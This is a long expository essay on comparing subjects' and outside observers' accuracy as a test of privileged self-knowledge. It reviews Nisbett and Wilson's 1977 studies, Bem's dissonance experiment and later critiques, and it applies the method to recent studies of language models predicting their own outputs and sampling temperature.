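# Testing privileged self-knowledge by comparing subjects with outside observers, in people and language models

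## What the comparison between subject and observer measures

People usually take a person's word about her own mind over anyone else's. One way to test whether they should is to ask the person and an outsider the same question and check both answers against the facts. Social psychologists began making this comparison in the 1960s and 1970s. Since 2024, AI researchers have run a version of it on language models to find out whether a model has any knowledge of itself that a second model could not have learned by observing the first.

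Suppose a woman says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. A stranger who did not attend, and knows only that she enjoyed it, gives the same explanation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) discussed a similar case in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They suspected that the party-goer had asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and checked only that his worst enemies had not come, without examining his own enjoyment.

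The woman may have direct access to the cause of her enjoyment, meaning that she knows it without inferring it from her behaviour, her circumstances or a general theory. Or she may have inferred it from a causal theory, a belief she already held about what makes people enjoy parties. Her confidence does not show which of these happened, since judging that an explanation is plausible may feel like introspection. The stranger can only have inferred the cause, so the stranger's answer shows how accurate inference alone can be.

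The check for enemies complicates this a little, because the woman knows who her enemies are and the stranger does not. She may therefore explain her evening better than he can, even if she infers the whole explanation. She would then have privileged access, in the sense that she uses information about herself that outside observers lack, but no direct access to what caused her enjoyment. Most philosophers would require more than this before calling her explanation introspection. Eric Schwitzgebel remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* that few would say a man who learns he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has introspected.

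### Bem's observers

In 1967, the social psychologist Daryl Bem used this kind of comparison to argue against the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger had proposed a decade earlier. Festinger held that people who act against their own views without a good enough reason feel discomfort, and relieve it by changing those views. In the best-known experiment, which Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks and then told a waiting woman that the tasks were fun. Some received $1 for saying so and others $20. Those who received $1 rated the tasks more favourably afterwards. Festinger thought they came to believe the lie because $1 was too little to justify telling it.

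Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. A student who notices himself praising a task for a dollar can conclude that he must have liked it, just as an onlooker would. To test this, Bem had 75 undergraduates listen to a tape describing Bob Downing, a student who had done the same dull tasks. A third of them heard nothing further. The rest learned that Bob had accepted either $1 or $20 to recommend the tasks to the next participant, and heard a recording of him doing it. All of them then estimated how Bob would rate the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5.

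Festinger and Carlsmith's students rated the tasks +1.35 on average when paid a dollar to lie, −0.05 when paid twenty dollars and −0.45 when not asked to lie. Bem's listeners estimated these ratings as +0.52, −1.96 and −1.56. Their estimates were 0.8 to 1.9 points too low, but they also gave a higher rating for the smaller payment, which was the odd result that dissonance theory was meant to explain. Bem concluded that if outsiders can arrive at the subjects' reports from public facts, there is no need to suppose that the subjects used private ones. Nisbett and Wilson quote him loosely as rejecting "a fount of privileged knowledge".

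This argument appeals to simplicity, and the subjects and the listeners may still have reached similar ratings by different routes. The students might have felt discomfort and changed their minds because of it, while the listeners worked out what someone in Bob's position would probably think. *Dissonance and self-perception*, a later review by Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, applied Bem's account to cases in which people act roughly in line with their attitudes, and dissonance theory to cases in which they act against them. Calling a dull task fun looks like the second kind of case, so Festinger's theory would cover Bem's own example. Bem also limited his claim in 1972, holding that people are in the position of outside observers only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records.

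The experiment also had no measure of the students' attitudes other than their own reports, which matters for all the work built on it. Bem could show that the listeners' ratings resembled the students' ratings, but not that either group was right.

### What a test needs

A comparison that can speak to accuracy needs four things:

- a ground truth, meaning a fact about the subject that the experimenter has measured independently of what anyone reports;
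- the subject's report;
- the observer's report, in answer to the same question and with no access to the subject's inner states;
- a baseline, which is the score that someone could get by guessing sensibly.

The party example has no ground truth. To get one, an experimenter would have to vary the guest list, send comparable people to each version of the party, and measure how much the company changed their enjoyment. Ground truth is far easier to get for a language model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether their reply to a given request would be an even or an odd number. They then gave each model the request itself in a separate session and looked at the reply.

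Their work also shows why the baseline matters. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone who always answers "even" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the particular sequence. Binder and colleagues count a model as failing the task if it doesn't beat this baseline.

With all four in hand, the quantity of interest is a subtraction:

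self-advantage = the subject's accuracy about itself − the observer's accuracy about the subject

If a subject answers 85% of questions correctly and an observer answers 78% correctly, the subject has a self-advantage of seven percentage points. If their scores are equal, the result is a tie. Nisbett and Wilson in effect made a positive self-advantage their criterion for awareness. They argued that psychologists should judge whether people are aware of an influence by whether they report it more accurately than observers who have only a general description of the situation, rather than just by whether they report it correctly.

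The difference between the subject's and observer's scores doesn't show how high either score is. If both score 80% on questions where always giving the same answer would also score 80%, they tie, but neither has shown any knowledge of the particular case. If both score 95% on the same questions, they also tie, but the observer has shown that outside evidence is enough to get nearly everything right. A published self-advantage is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies and the baseline.

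### A tie is different from agreement

Subject and observer tie when they are equally accurate, and agree when they give similar answers, whether or not the answers are true. Bem found that they agreed, at least about which payment went with the more favorable opinion. He could not have found a tie, because he had no ground truth.

A subject and an observer can be equally accurate and still give different answers. Suppose a woman and an observer each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about her behaviour and each get 80 right, so the self-advantage is zero. If they miss the same 20 questions, they agree on every answer. But if they miss entirely different sets of 20, they disagree on 40 questions, and each has information the other lacks.

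Agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence of a shared source than agreement on right ones. Suppose the woman and the observer each get 20 of the 100 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about 4 questions and both be right on about 64. If they are using the same causal theory, they will both be wrong on 20 and both be right on 80. A shared source therefore raises the number of joint successes by a quarter and the number of joint errors fivefold. Two people who reach their answers in different ways can still agree on a true answer because it is true, but their agreement on the same false answer needs another explanation. This is why Nisbett and Wilson put so much weight on their observers repeating the subjects' mistakes.

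A subject and an observer can make the same errors without using the same method. Some questions mislead nearly everyone, because of their wording or because the case is unusual, and a subject with some direct access to her own states might get the same ones wrong as an observer who has none. The evidence for a shared method is stronger when there are many possible wrong answers and the two keep choosing the same one. Even then, it covers only the questions they got wrong, and the subject may have answered others using a source the observer lacks.

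### Causes, behaviour and present states

What the comparison measures also depends on what the experimenter asks about. The party-goer was explaining what caused a response. Questions about causes have a ground truth only where someone has varied the supposed cause and recorded what changed. Nisbett and Wilson were most sceptical of people's answers to these questions, because they thought people might have no access at all to the processes that link a stimulus to a judgment.

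An experimenter can also ask a subject about future or hypothetical behaviour, such as whether she will vote next month, or what she would do if a friend asked her for money. The experimenter can often check the answer by waiting to see what she does, but it is less obvious that introspection would help her answer. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a voter who wonders whether she will be depressed if her candidate loses. She may know by introspection how she feels about the election now, but introspection alone cannot tell her what her future mood will be. She may still forecast it better than a stranger, because she remembers previous elections. The equivalent for a language model is self-prediction, in which the model answers a question about what it would do if given a certain input. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation, working out internally what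 it would answer and then identifying the property in question, such as whether the answer is an even number.

Subjects and observers can also be compared on the subject's present states, such as what she is attending to, whether she is in pain, and what she intends. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know such things better than observers do, and treated their doubts about causes as a separate matter. Psychologists most expect the subject to win on these states, but the comparison is also hardest to run on them in people because ground truth is so hard to get. The best evidence that someone has a headache, for example, is generally that she says so.

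A result about one sort of question does not necessarily apply to the others. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, accepts that language models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, but denies that this demonstrates any explicit awareness of their own processing.

### What a language model is, and what it could know about itself

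A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word-fragment that might come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The user's text is called the prompt. The scores depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Finetuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers use it to teach a model to answer questions about itself and to teach a second model to act as its observer.

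The model computes many intermediate numbers, called internal activations, between the prompt and the scores. These are the nearest thing it has to an inner state. Someone who reads only the prompt and the reply can't see them, but researchers who have the model's weights can record them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore defines a model's privileged access as information about its own internal state that is available to the model but not to an outside observer.

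Sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each fragment. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5 and about 62% at 2. At 0 it always picks the top-scoring candidate, so Binder and colleagues used that setting when they checked whether a model had correctly predicted its own reply.

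Temperature is also a convenient test of self-knowledge because the experimenter sets the value and so knows the correct answer. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models to estimate whether their temperature was high or low. In some cases a model reviewed its own text, judged it sober and consistent, and correctly answered "low". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting caused the text, which in turn caused the report.

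Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a patient would pass the same test if he woke up, read a thermometer that someone else had used on him, and announced that he had a fever. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The researchers then gave other models the sentence and a description of the request, and asked them to judge the writer's temperature. The writers judged their own temperature no more accurately than these observers did, and neither did better than chance.

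The subjects and observers tied at the baseline, so the result cannot show that outside evidence is enough to get the answer right. It is evidence against the idea that these models were reading their own settings. It is much weaker evidence against privileged access in general, because temperature is an unpromising place to look for it. The software applies the temperature setting after the model has computed its scores, and the model can infer the setting only from the text so far, which the observers could also read.

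## The first observer comparisons, 1977

People who are asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them, but when asked why they took their job, they give reasons. Nisbett and Wilson, then at the University of Michigan, thought people might know no more about how they chose the job than about how they remembered the name. Several cognitive psychologists had already suggested that people cannot observe their own higher mental processes, such as judging and choosing, but they cited no data on those processes. They also didn't explain why people answer questions about these processes so fluently, or why the answers are sometimes right.

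### The claim

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain how something influenced them by judging how plausible it is that such a thing would have that effect, rather than by remembering the process. The causal theory behind the judgment may come from an explicit rule, such as stopping at traffic lights, from an unspoken assumption, such as that receiving flowers pleases people, or from experience, as when a golfer has noticed that he is grouchy after a bad round. In unfamiliar cases, people can judge by whether the supposed cause and the response have similar associations. An observer from the same culture can make most of these judgments just as well.

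Two predictions follow. Subjects' reports should be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals, and should tend to be wrong otherwise. Subjects should also be "neither more nor less accurate, in general," than observers who answer the same questions. "In general" allows for exceptions, and the paper later describes some.

Much of the paper reviews cases in which people named the wrong causes. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the interviewers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. This mistake alone does not show where their explanations came from, because they could have been introspecting badly. To find out whether a causal theory would produce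 the same explanations, an experimenter has to question people who have only such a theory to rely on.

### Observers who made the same mistakes

The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had already done this. In many experiments, they found that a person is less likely to help someone in distress when more people are present, for instance when several people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room. Their subjects denied that the others had influenced them, however tactfully or bluntly the experimenters asked. Latané and Darley then described the experiments in detail to people who had not taken part. These observers also said that the presence of others would not affect what they or anyone else did.

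Nisbett and Wilson saw a weakness in this evidence. Both groups may have been reluctant to admit that something as trivial as the number of bystanders could decide whether a person helps someone in danger. Their agreement could have come from that reluctance rather than from a shared causal theory.

They therefore ran small studies of their own, mostly on topics in which participants had little pride at stake. In one, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target word from 10% to 20%. When the experimenters asked why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall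 nearly all of the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

When asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected their answers. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students each cue had influenced by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the target word from the number of cued students who gave it. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. Suppose 20 out of 100 cued students say "Tide" and 10 out of 100 uncued students do. The cue then accounts for about 10 answers, and if 5 students report an influence, the ratio is 50%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, no students reported an influence even though the cue had one, and for others, more than twice as many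 students reported an influence as the cue had probably affected.

Observers heard a description of the study and judged how likely each cue was to affect its target word. Their judgments correlated positively with the students' reports. Both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects, so if anything the students and observers favoured cues with weaker effects. Such agreement on wrong answers suggests a shared source, but the paper gives no figures for these correlations, and the agreement may have been modest.

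In two other studies, the observers were participants from a different condition. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some read the full scene, while others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without both. Removing either passage changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said that the passage had increased the impact. Two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby thought it had made a difference, and of these, five said it had increased the impact for every two who said it had reduced it.

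The students whose copies lacked a passage then read it and said how it would have affected them. Their predictions were very close to the mistaken reports. The same thing happened when 75 male students estimated how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. A phrase assuring some of them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage" had no effect on their estimates. Most of the students who had read the phrase said it had affected them, usually by making them willing to take more, and those who had not read it tended to think it would have affected them.

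These observers predicted their own reactions and had read everything except the passage. The comparison is tight because the two groups differed only in whether they had read the passage in context. But both groups were also asked much the same question, and asking whether a graphic passage added to a scene somewhat implies that it did. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique in the *Journal for the Theory of Social Behaviour*, argued that the 1977 data do not hold up when such demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that hint at the answer the experimenter expects, are analysed. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that such hints could have contributed to the results of the studies in which the stimulus had no effect.

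The experimenters also acted as observers, because they had to predict what would influence subjects in order to pick situations in which they thought subjects would be wrong about it. Most of the stimuli they expected to influence subjects had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect had one. For example, they found the position effect while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They wrote that their predictions were generally no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

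### The job applicant's file

In all these comparisons, subjects and observers were both wrong. If both rely on causal theories, they should also both be right when those theories happen to be correct. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment to produce both results. Nisbett and Wilson described it in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, working from an unpublished 1976 manuscript, and Nisbett and Bellows published it as a journal article later in 1977. The figures below come from Nisbett and Wilson's description and are worth checking against the article before reuse.

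Female subjects read a long file on a woman who was applying to be a counsellor at a crisis intervention centre. It included a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of an interview with the centre's director. The experimenters varied five factors:

- the file either made clear that the applicant was physically attractive or left out her appearance;
- it either gave her superb academic credentials or left them out;
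- it either included or omitted an incident in which she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk;
- it either included or omitted a serious car accident in her past;
- the experimenters told the subject that she would meet either this applicant or a different one.

They varied the five factors independently, which allows 32 combinations. The ground truth for each factor was its measured effect on the ratings. The effect of the coffee, for instance, was the average rating from subjects who read about it minus the average from subjects who did not, with the other four factors balanced across the two groups.

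Each subject judged how much she liked the applicant, how intelligent the applicant was, and how sympathetically and flexibly the applicant would deal with clients' problems. The subject then rated how the factors had influenced each judgment on a seven-point scale. For liking, the scale ran from increasing it a great deal to decreasing it a great deal. The observers saw no files. They used the same scale to answer questions about bare summaries, such as how knowing that someone was quite physically attractive would affect their liking for her.

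Nisbett and Bellows expected the subjects to do much better on intelligence than on the other judgments, because people learn from their culture what should count as evidence of intelligence. It is less clear what should make someone likeable or flexible. They also chose some of the factors because earlier research suggested they had effects few people would guess. For example, people tend to rate a stranger more favourably if they expect to meet her.

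For each judgment, the experimenters averaged the subjects' reports about each factor, averaged the observers' predictions, and compared both with the real effects. The correlations were as follows.

| Judgment | Subjects' reports and observers' predictions | Subjects' reports and real effects | Observers' predictions and real effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 | .98 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 | no figure; "highly similar" to subjects' |
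| Sympathy | .84 | .14 | no figure; "highly similar" to subjects' |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 | no figure; "highly similar" to subjects' |

The missing figures can be partly reconstructed, because two sets of numbers that correlate strongly with each other cannot have very different correlations with a third. For liking, the observers' predictions correlated .89 with the subjects' reports, which correlated −.31 with the truth, so the observers' predictions can't have correlated much above .2 with the truth. For sympathy and flexibility, the same calculation gives a range of possible correlations more than 1 point wide, so the only evidence that observers and subjects were about equally accurate on those judgments is the description "highly similar".

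Nisbett and Wilson thought it highly unlikely that subjects and observers could have reached such similar answers by different means. But each correlation is based on only five factors, so it has to reach about .88 to be significant by the usual standard. The correlations for sympathy and flexibility are lower than that, although the fact that all four are high is some evidence of a real relationship. Correlations also don't measure differences in scale, so subjects who reported every effect as twice its real size would still get a perfect 1. And because the experimenters averaged the reports before comparing them with the effects, the correlations don't show what any one subject knew. This became the main statistical criticism of the experiment.

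### Accurate reports that are no evidence of access

In Nisbett and Bellows's study, the subjects as a group were almost perfectly right about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but observers who had never seen the file did just as well. The correlations were .94 for subjects and .98 for observers, a self-advantage of −.04. Accurate reports about causes can therefore come from general knowledge alone. This result matters because the intelligence judgment is an ordinary case. Both groups failed on liking, and if the study had asked only about that, a defender of introspection could have replied that people know the ordinary causes of their judgments and miss only the odd ones.

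Psychologists had usually treated a correct verbal report as evidence of awareness. By that standard, the subjects were aware of what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson called the standard "misleading and overgenerous" and used this result to argue for their stricter criterion, that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to experts. Researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they weighed various test scores or financial indicators, and had compared the answers with the weights implied by their actual decisions. An earlier review had stressed how badly the two matched. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost every study found some match, since they knew of little other evidence that people could correctly report how they weighed information.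 But clinicians learn in training which scores should matter, and they may be repeating what they learned.

To test this, the paper recommends "causal theory controls". An experimenter could ask a clinician what weights she would use before she sees any cases, what weights the average clinician uses, or what weights her training recommended. Her report about her own decisions would then count towards awareness only to the extent that it is more accurate than these answers. The paper suggests that a stockbroker's account of how his neighbour weighs stocks might predict the stockbroker's own choices as well as his account of himself does.

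This standard is hard to meet when the cause is obvious. In one of the paper's examples, a stranger walks up to a man and hits him. The man dislikes the stranger and correctly says why. Any observer would give the same reason, so under the new criterion his report is not evidence of awareness, even if he is aware of the cause. The intelligence judgment has the same problem. The observers were at .98, so the subjects could have beaten them by at most .02.

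The intelligence result is therefore good evidence that people can report causes accurately without introspection, but it can't show that these subjects didn't introspect. Nisbett and Wilson claimed more than this when they concluded that even correct reports "are not due to direct introspective awareness". *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects that Nisbett and Wilson confounded the test by treating similar answers from observers and subjects as evidence against access. A subject with access to her reasons and an observer with a correct causal theory would also give similar answers.

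A partial replication suggests another way a report can be accurate. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, gave 96 business students a similar file, varying only the academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They told half to form an overall impression of the applicant and half to memorise as many details as they could. All the students then made the same four kinds of judgment, and those who had seen a given piece of information said how much it had affected each judgment. Across the 12 combinations of information and judgment, reported and real effects correlated .25 in the impression group and .97 in the memorising group.

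The memorisers' reports may have been more accurate because their judgments followed a causal theory that both groups shared, rather than because they had better access to their reasons. The impression group's reports correlated .85 with the real effects in the memorising group, far more than with the effects in their own. The two groups' reports also correlated .85 with each other, so everyone seems to have held roughly the same theory. Beauvois and Cambon think that people who are busy memorising draw few conclusions as they read, and so rely on their theory when they have to judge. Their reports are then accurate because the theory produced the judgment. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that this also explains the intelligence ratings in the original experiment. The study supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because it had no separate observer group and 12 data points are still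 few.

### The limits that Nisbett and Wilson conceded

Nisbett and Wilson give two reasons why some of their subjects may have been less mistaken than they look. First, a word pair can double the number of people who say "Tide" and still be only one of several things each person needed to say it. A student who mentioned his mother's detergent may have named a more important cause. Second, the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them may have suspected that it had, but not wanted to look silly. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that their studies can't show that people could never report accurately. Their subjects answered seconds or minutes after the event, with no warning that the question was coming. People might do better if an experimenter coached them in introspection or interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

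Nisbett and Wilson's largest concession is that a subject's knowledge of private facts, such as the party-goer's knowledge of who his enemies are, sometimes makes the subject's explanation better than an observer's. They call this knowledge of content, as opposed to process. A man who knows he has always loathed strangers who slap him on the back can explain his irritation at a party better than an observer who has never met him. Someone who knows that she was not paying attention to something, or that she was pursuing a private purpose, can also rule out explanations that an observer might accept.

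This is a problem for their criterion. The man at the party gives a more accurate report than the observer, so by the criterion he is aware of what influenced him. But by the paper's own account, he has only combined a fact about his past with an inference anyone could make. Nisbett and Wilson thought such cases might be rare, because most people hold the same beliefs about what affects them as everyone around them. They did not count such cases, and the Nisbett and Bellows experiment was unlikely to reveal them, since too few subjects would have had a relevant personal history with any of the five factors to change the group's average.

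A self-advantage can also appear when the subject has no private facts. Suppose an 18-year-old says that a loud band made her enjoy a party more. A 40-year-old who imagines himself there may predict that the band would have spoiled it. She is more accurate about her own evening, but only because he answered for himself. He would probably be right if the experimenter asked how the band would affect an 18-year-old. The observers in the job-applicant experiment also answered for themselves, so the comparison was valid only if they held much the same causal theories as the subjects.

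Private knowledge can also make a subject less accurate, if something that had no effect was more vivid to her than to an outside observer. In another of the 1977 studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. Afterwards, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect. An observer who knew about the film but not the saw would have had no reason to blame the noise.

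## Group averages and individual accuracy

Nisbett and Bellows compared averages, so their correlation of .94 for intelligence shows only that the subjects were right as a group. Many of them could still have been wrong about themselves. Smith and Miller objected to this approach in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, their 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, and argued that several of the 1977 studies used inappropriate statistical tests. An analysis of group means treats differences between people as noise, but the question was whether each person knew what had influenced her.

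### How averaging can create a tie

Suppose an experimenter has measured how much weight each of two people gives to three factors when judging a job applicant. Both report their own weights correctly. The observers know nothing about either person, so they guess the same weights for both.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A's weights, and A's report | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Person B's weights, and B's report | 0 | 7 | 2 |
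| Average of A and B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Every observer's answer | 3 | 4 | 2 |

If the experimenter averages first, the subjects' reports and the observers' answers both match the real weights perfectly, so the two groups tie. If she scores each person separately, the subjects are still perfectly accurate, but the observers miss A by 3, 3 and 0 points, an average of 2, and miss B by the same amount.

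Averaging can also hide an advantage for the observers. Suppose A reports 0, 7 and 2, and B reports 6, 1 and 2. The group averages are still 3, 4 and 2, but each subject is wrong by an average of 4 points per factor, twice as much as the observers. The averages would also be the same if both subjects reported 3, 4 and 2, but then the subjects and observers would be equally accurate.

How much a group average misleads about individuals depends on how much they differ. If everyone gave the three factors the same weights, an observer who knew the average weights would also know each person's. Nisbett and Bellows's subjects may have judged intelligence in fairly similar ways. They probably differed more over what made the applicant likeable, so the group averages for that judgment are a poorer guide to any one subject.

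The original correlations are also imprecise, because each rests on only five factors, however many women took part. A standard 95% interval runs from about .34 to nearly 1 for the subjects' .94 on intelligence, and from about −.94 to .79 for their −.31 on liking. These intervals are rough, because the method assumes the factors were sampled at random, but the experimenters chose them. Even so, Nisbett and Wilson had little basis for calling the subjects' accuracy on the other three judgments "literally nil".

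### Smith and Miller's reanalysis

Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each subject's judgments with her own reports. As MacCoun explains in *In Search of Introspection* (1983), a master's thesis that reviews this debate, the correlations were small but statistically significant. Subjects who said a factor had influenced a judgment tended to give above-average ratings on that judgment. Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence of access.

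The reanalysis is certainly evidence that information was lost in averaging each group's answers. But an above-average rating is a poor measure of a factor's influence, since a woman may have liked the applicant for other reasons. She could also infer from her own high rating that the applicant's good looks must have helped, and an observer who had seen the rating could infer the same. The 1977 observers had not seen it, and they answered for themselves rather than for a particular subject, so they could not predict how subjects would differ. The reanalysis therefore doesn't measure a self-advantage.

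Rescoring the data also couldn't give every subject a useful individual score. Each subject reported only on the factors in her version of the file, which could contain any number of them from none to all five. If the experimenters used the 32 versions equally often, half of the subjects reported on two factors or fewer.

Smith and Miller also argued that no result could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory. If subjects report a cause correctly, the theory's defenders can say that the cause was plausible, and if subjects get it wrong, that it was implausible. Defenders can use the distinction between content and process in the same way, by counting accurate reports as knowledge of content and inaccurate ones as ignorance of process. MacCoun thinks researchers can repair these flaws by setting their definitions in advance. Nisbett and Bellows had partly done this by predicting that subjects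 would be most accurate about intelligence.

### One version per person

Each subject in the 1977 study saw only one version of the file, so no scoring method could show how she would have responded to another. Suppose a woman reads that the applicant spilled her coffee and rates the applicant 5 out of 7 for likeability. To find out how the spill affected that rating, the experimenter would need to know how the same woman would have rated the same applicant without it. Comparing women who read about the spill with women who didn't gives only the average effect.

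An average effect can be zero even when the individual effects are large. If the coffee raises the rating by 2 points for half the women and lowers it by 2 points for the other half, the mean rating will be the same with or without the coffee. A woman who says the coffee made her like the applicant more may be right, and so may a woman who says the opposite, but the experimenter will mark both wrong.

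This might explain some of the apparent mistakes in the *Rabbit, Run* study, where neither passage had a detectable average effect. Five students said that the description of the baby had increased the scene's impact for every two who said it had reduced it. They could all have been right if the reductions were two and a half times as large as the increases. The passage about the crib is harder to explain this way, because 86% of the students said it had increased the impact. The reductions for the other 14% would have had to be about six times as large as the increases.

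Smith and Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causality in a way that denied subjects access to it. If a cause is a difference between two groups, a subject in only one of them cannot observe it. The experimenters couldn't observe it either until they compared the groups. MacCoun adds that researchers usually choose such designs to keep subjects from noticing the variable of interest, as in a drug trial that uses a placebo.

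*Self-reports on mental processes* (Nihm, 1984), a short response to the psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner, describes the ideal conditions for proving that people lack self-insight. The experimenter deceives people about the study, shows each of them one condition, and asks them to identify what she manipulated. When they fail, she concludes that they don't understand the causes of their own behaviour. In the 1977 work, the shoppers who first had to explain their choice of stockings without prompting faced something close to this test, but Nisbett and Bellows named each factor and asked about its effect, so their subjects didn't have to discover what the experimenters had varied.

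Showing each person several versions solves the measurement problem, but Nisbett and his colleague Lee Ross pointed out in 1980 that it also lets subjects learn about themselves by watching their own ratings. A woman who notices that she keeps giving attractive applicants high marks can report that looks matter to her, but anyone else who saw the marks could report the same. Nisbett and Ross also wrote that "life itself has a between design", meaning that the one-version design is closer to ordinary experience, in which nobody meets the same person twice with a single trait changed.

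### Questions that hint at their answers

Hints in the procedure can lead subjects and observers to give the same answers, whichever way the experimenter scores them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, the 1981 critique by Adair and Spinner, raises this problem for the 1977 observer comparisons. Psychologists already used a similar procedure, called a pre-inquiry, to look for such hints, which they call demand characteristics. They describe an experiment to people who have not taken part and ask them how they would behave. If these outsiders can work out what subjects are supposed to do, the real subjects could have worked it out too, and may have acted accordingly.

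A match between outsiders and subjects may therefore mean only that both followed the same hint. They can also match because the subjects know their reasons and the outsiders guess them, so the hint further confounds the comparison. Adair and Spinner concluded that the pre-inquiry has limits in research on social behaviour. They extended the warning to questionnaires that subjects fill in after an experiment, because those questions can also suggest answers.

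An experimenter can reduce this problem by asking about some factors she expects to have no effect, and by asking half of the participants whether a factor raised their judgment and the other half whether it lowered it. If the answers follow the wording, they reflect the hint in the question. Adair and Spinner thought psychologists should keep using verbal reports, which they considered a rich source of data, and accused Nisbett and Wilson of reviewing the earlier research selectively.

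### Studies that scored each person

In the early 1980s, several psychologists had each subject judge many cases. A subject might rate how much she would like each of 32 fictitious people, whose traits the experimenter varied independently. The experimenter could then calculate how much each trait had changed that subject's ratings and compare the result with her own report of the trait's influence. Experimenters scored each subject's accuracy before averaging across subjects. The figures below for the studies of 1980 to 1982 come from MacCoun's review.

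In White's 1980 study, subjects rated 32 people on a nine-point scale, using four pieces of information about each. Some reported their reasons immediately after each judgment, and others a week after finishing. Those who reported immediately were significantly more accurate on three of the traits. When White averaged across subjects, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the difference disappeared.

White's comparison group was made up of subjects who had presumably forgotten how they made their judgments but still held their own causal theories. They are a useful control because they keep any personal theories that a stranger would lack. Sprangers and colleagues disputed White's result in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987). They reanalysed the data and found no evidence that remembering the process had made the reports more accurate.

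Wright and Rip (1981) used observers who knew the subjects well. They asked 140 high-school juniors and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges that varied on five factors. Each family member then rated how desirable the levels of each factor had been in his or her own ranking, and estimated the other two members' ratings. People's reports about themselves were significantly more accurate than their relatives' reports about them, and accounted for 40% more variance. The 40% could be a difference in percentage points or a relative increase, so if the relatives accounted for 20% of the variance, the subjects may have accounted for 60% or only 28%.

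The subjects could also remember how they had ranked the colleges, which their relatives apparently didn't know. The relatives had ranked the colleges too, but by their own preferences. A student who remembers putting all the small colleges at the bottom of her list can, without introspecting, report that size mattered to her.

In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some subjects to rely heavily on factors that people otherwise tended to ignore. They gave half the subjects the impression that certain factors ought to matter more, and asked the others to recall accurately what they had done. Subjects who had relied on the unconventional factors tended to give less accurate reports, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. But the subjects asked to recall accurately still did significantly better than observers.

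Kraut and Lewis (1982) told their subjects in advance that they would have to report what influenced their judgments. The reported and actual influences correlated .42. When Kraut and Lewis statistically controlled for the expectations of uninformed observers, the correlation fell to .15, which was weak but reliable. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in actual influences at first, and about 2% of the variation left after controlling for the observers' expectations.

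This remainder is evidence that the subjects knew something the observers didn't, but it doesn't show which group was more accurate. Suppose the subjects' reports correlated .60 with the observers' expectations. The two published figures would then imply that the observers' expectations correlated about .53 with the actual influences, compared with .42 for the subjects' reports. The observers would have been more accurate overall, even though the subjects had some information of their own.

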